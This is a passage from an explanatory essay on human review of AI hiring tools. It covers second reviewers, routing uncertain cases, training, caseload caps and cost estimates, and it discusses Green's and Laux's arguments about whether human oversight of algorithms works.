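No published trial appears to have tested this in hiring. A CV can't show who would have done the job well, so an employer might also interview a few of the sampled applicants, including some the tool scored badly for no obvious reason.

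### A second reviewer

Two people can review the same application without seeing each other's decisions. Whether that catches more errors depends on the rule for combining their decisions.

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters using the 85% accurate tool had a hit rate of roughly 50% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 20%. The table shows what would happen over 100 applications if two such recruiters made their mistakes independently.

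| Who can override the tool | Tool's errors fixed | Correct results reversed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 7.5 | 17.0 | 75.5 |
| Either of two | 11.3 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Two who agree | 3.8 | 3.4 | 85.4 |

Letting either of two recruiters override the tool catches the most errors but gives the worst results. Requiring both to agree gives the best results, mainly because it prevents bad overrides, but it catches fewer errors than one recruiter working alone. An employer that worries most about losing good applicants could let either recruiter advance someone the tool had rejected, but require both to agree before turning down someone it had recommended. This would lead to more interviews with unsuitable people.

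Real reviewers don't make independent mistakes, especially if they have both seen the same score. Epping and colleagues found that extra votes made results worse when most individuals missed the rare cases. Becker and colleagues report that one visual search study found that a second searcher reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another found that it didn't. They add that double reading may be too expensive for many workplaces. It doubles the reading time, and somebody has to settle disagreements.

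### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Employers can save that time by letting the tool decide the clear cases and sending recruiters the doubtful ones. A more elaborate version, called "learning to defer", trains the tool to hand over the cases that a person would probably judge better. Punzi and colleagues mention it as one of the design choices in their questions about automation bias.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and the 300 with the lowest confidence scores contain 70 of the errors. If a recruiter reviews only those 300, 23% of the recommendations they see are wrong instead of 10%, so looking for errors is less tedious and an override is more likely to be justified. The other 30 errors are among the 700 recommendations that nobody reviews.

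Those 30 could include some of the worst. The payroll candidate scored 46 against a cut-off of 60 because the parser missed a job. If the employer sends only scores between 50 and 70 to a recruiter, this candidate is rejected automatically. The tool calculated the score correctly from wrong data, so nothing about the score would have looked doubtful.

Better triggers would use the data as well as the score. Software can easily detect a five-year gap in a parsed work history, a two-column layout, or a score that changes when the tool runs again. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks like these for anything that doesn't require judgement, which lets people concentrate on the rest.

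Selective routing also adds legal obligations, because applicants whom no recruiter sees receive solely automated decisions. In the EU, the employer then needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and usually has to offer human intervention. This may still be more honest than having a manager confirm all 1,000 decisions without reviewing them.

### Training on the tool's mistakes

Recruiters could practise on past cases in which the tool was wrong, decide whether to override it, and then learn the correct answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with known wrong cases, but again gives no evidence on whether it works. The idea is plausible because recruiters normally get little feedback, and Berger and colleagues found signs that explanations work better when people learn the outcome.

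Training alone probably won't be enough. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about their biases beforehand. There is only weak evidence that the implicit association test, which some participants in Wilson's study took before choosing candidates, works as a safeguard.

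Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A recruiter who assesses a batch of CVs unaided each month stays able to do the job and keeps some independent sense of what a good application looks like. The employer also gets a set of decisions that the tool did not influence, which it can compare with the tool's scores.

### Limits on cases per hour

These changes work only if recruiters have time to review applications. Wilson's participants had four minutes for five CVs. Norton (2026) reports in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* that this matches the time real screeners typically spend, about a minute per CV. A cap of 20 applications an hour would triple that to three minutes.

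The evidence for capping caseloads is mostly indirect. Polish counsellors with about five minutes per interview rarely changed a profile, and the recruiters in Avery's field experiment became less useful as the day went on. No trial appears to have varied recruiters' caseloads and counted the errors they caught.

Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, either. Becker and colleagues cite a visual search experiment in which people had to wait before answering and still missed more targets when targets were rare. A recruiter who must spend three minutes on each CV can spend most of that time on something else. Mitchell and colleagues therefore combine breaks and task rotation with changes to incentives, such as dropping volume quotas. If a manager still praises whoever clears the most applications, recruiters will see a cap on that number as an obstacle.

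### Reviewer time for 1,000 applicants

Suppose a recruiter takes two minutes to read a CV and record a judgement, then 15 seconds to look at the tool's score. If the recruiter and the tool disagree in a fifth of cases, and the recruiter spends another two minutes on each of those CVs, the average is 2.65 minutes per applicant.

One employer reviews all 1,000 applicants this way. Another lets the tool accept the 30 highest scorers and reject the 720 lowest, sends the 250 in between to a judgement-first review, and re-reads a random 100 of those rejected, spending two minutes on each. As before, the tool has left out 15 good candidates. Assume ten of them are among the 250, and a recruiter who reads a good candidate's CV recognises the candidate as good 80% of the time.

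| | Judgement first for everyone | Uncertain cases plus a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| CVs read | 1,000 | 350 |
| Reviewer time | 44 hours | 14 hours |
| Working days, at four hours of review a day | 11 | 4 |
| Good candidates rescued, out of 15 | 12 | 8 or 9 |

The full review takes about 30 hours longer and saves three or four more people from mistaken rejection, or nearly nine hours for each person. That is easily worth the time for a senior post, but few employers would spend that long on a summer job with 10,000 applicants.

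The comparison depends heavily on how the good candidates scored. If only five of the 15 fall in the middle band, the cheaper design rescues about five people instead of eight or nine. This is plausible because parsing errors can lower a score a lot. An employer can estimate how many good candidates fall below the band only by reading some of the low scorers' applications, which is a good reason to keep the random sample even when it rescues almost nobody.

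### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Better review procedures might lead people to put too much trust in a safeguard that is failing. In an article about governments, Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues against all three approaches.

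People can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow a tool's bad advice, override its good advice, and don't reliably improve with explanations or training. Employers and agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Human oversight that doesn't work still reassures people, and an agency can answer concerns about a faulty tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green argues that if officials wouldn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

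The safeguard also shifts blame from the algorithm to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green gives an example closer to hiring. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the result a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

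A tool can be accurate and still have an unjust purpose, which even perfect reviewers wouldn't fix. Good oversight would then make the tool harder to oppose.

Green would require an agency to show in writing that a tool suits a decision before using it. The tool's role should be smaller the more individual judgement the decision needs and the less reliable the tool is. For example, choosing a head of nursing needs far more judgement than checking whether a nurse has a current licence.

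The agency would also have to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the tool, testing laypeople first and then the professionals who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse permission. Monitoring would continue afterwards, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

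Vaccaro's review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations replace claims that a human is in the loop with tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to disagree.

The proposal fits private employers less well. A public job centre could submit its report to a city council, but a supermarket chain has no equivalent body, and it won't want to publish its recruiters' error rates. Works councils or regulators might take on part of the city council's role.

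### Designing for reviewers nobody fully trusts

Johann Laux, of the University of Oxford, accepts that reviewers often lack the skills they need or have the wrong incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that voters can trust a government more safely when elections, courts and limited powers protect them from bad officials. Similarly, a jury has twelve members partly because one might be corrupt.

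Laux separates people who influence a decision as it happens from people who check it later, and offers six principles for overseeing both: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability through appeals and courts, and transparency. In hiring, an employer could apply these principles by publishing how many deliberately planted errors its recruiters catch, changing its outside auditor every few years, and letting applicants appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the rejection.

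This answers part of Green's objection. A recruiter's failure matters less if someone else is likely to find it, and published results make it harder to present a reviewer who never disagrees with the tool as real oversight. Laux also supports testing reviewers' competence, but warns that there may be no agreed standard to test them against for values such as fairness.

The proposal is a theory of institutions, and nobody has shown that it raises hit rates. Laux expects the principles to help more with incentives than with competence, and some of them conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after three years takes their knowledge of the tool with them.

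Making overseers legally liable for negligence, a possibility Laux raises, could also make the blame problem worse. If recruiters could be sued for missing an error while their employer set the caseload and chose the software, they would carry even more of the responsibility that Green thinks belongs higher up.

### What removing people would lose

Imperfect reviewers can still catch errors. In Allegheny County, hotline staff were less likely to follow the risk score when a fault had made the score wrong. Jobindex's recruiters chose a more even mix of men and women than they would have by taking the tool's top candidates. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result and rejects letting algorithms run on their own.

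How much people add depends on what the employer needs them to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a system fails, detecting individual errors, and working with the system to get better results than either would alone. Most of the discouraging experiments concern the last two. A recruiter who can't improve on ordinary scores might still notice a system failure, such as every new applicant's work history being blank.

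But human reviewers can also add errors. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made the 85% accurate tool's results worse, so justifying a review process requires counting the errors people add as well as the ones they catch.

An employer could test its review process before signing a contract. It could plant 50 parsing errors among 200 past applications and have someone establish which of the tool's other recommendations are factually wrong. Recruiters would then review the applications under the conditions they would have on the job, including the caseload. At 2.65 minutes per application, this would take each recruiter about nine hours. If they miss most of the planted errors, or reverse more correct recommendations than wrong ones, the employer should redesign the review and test it again, or not buy the tool.
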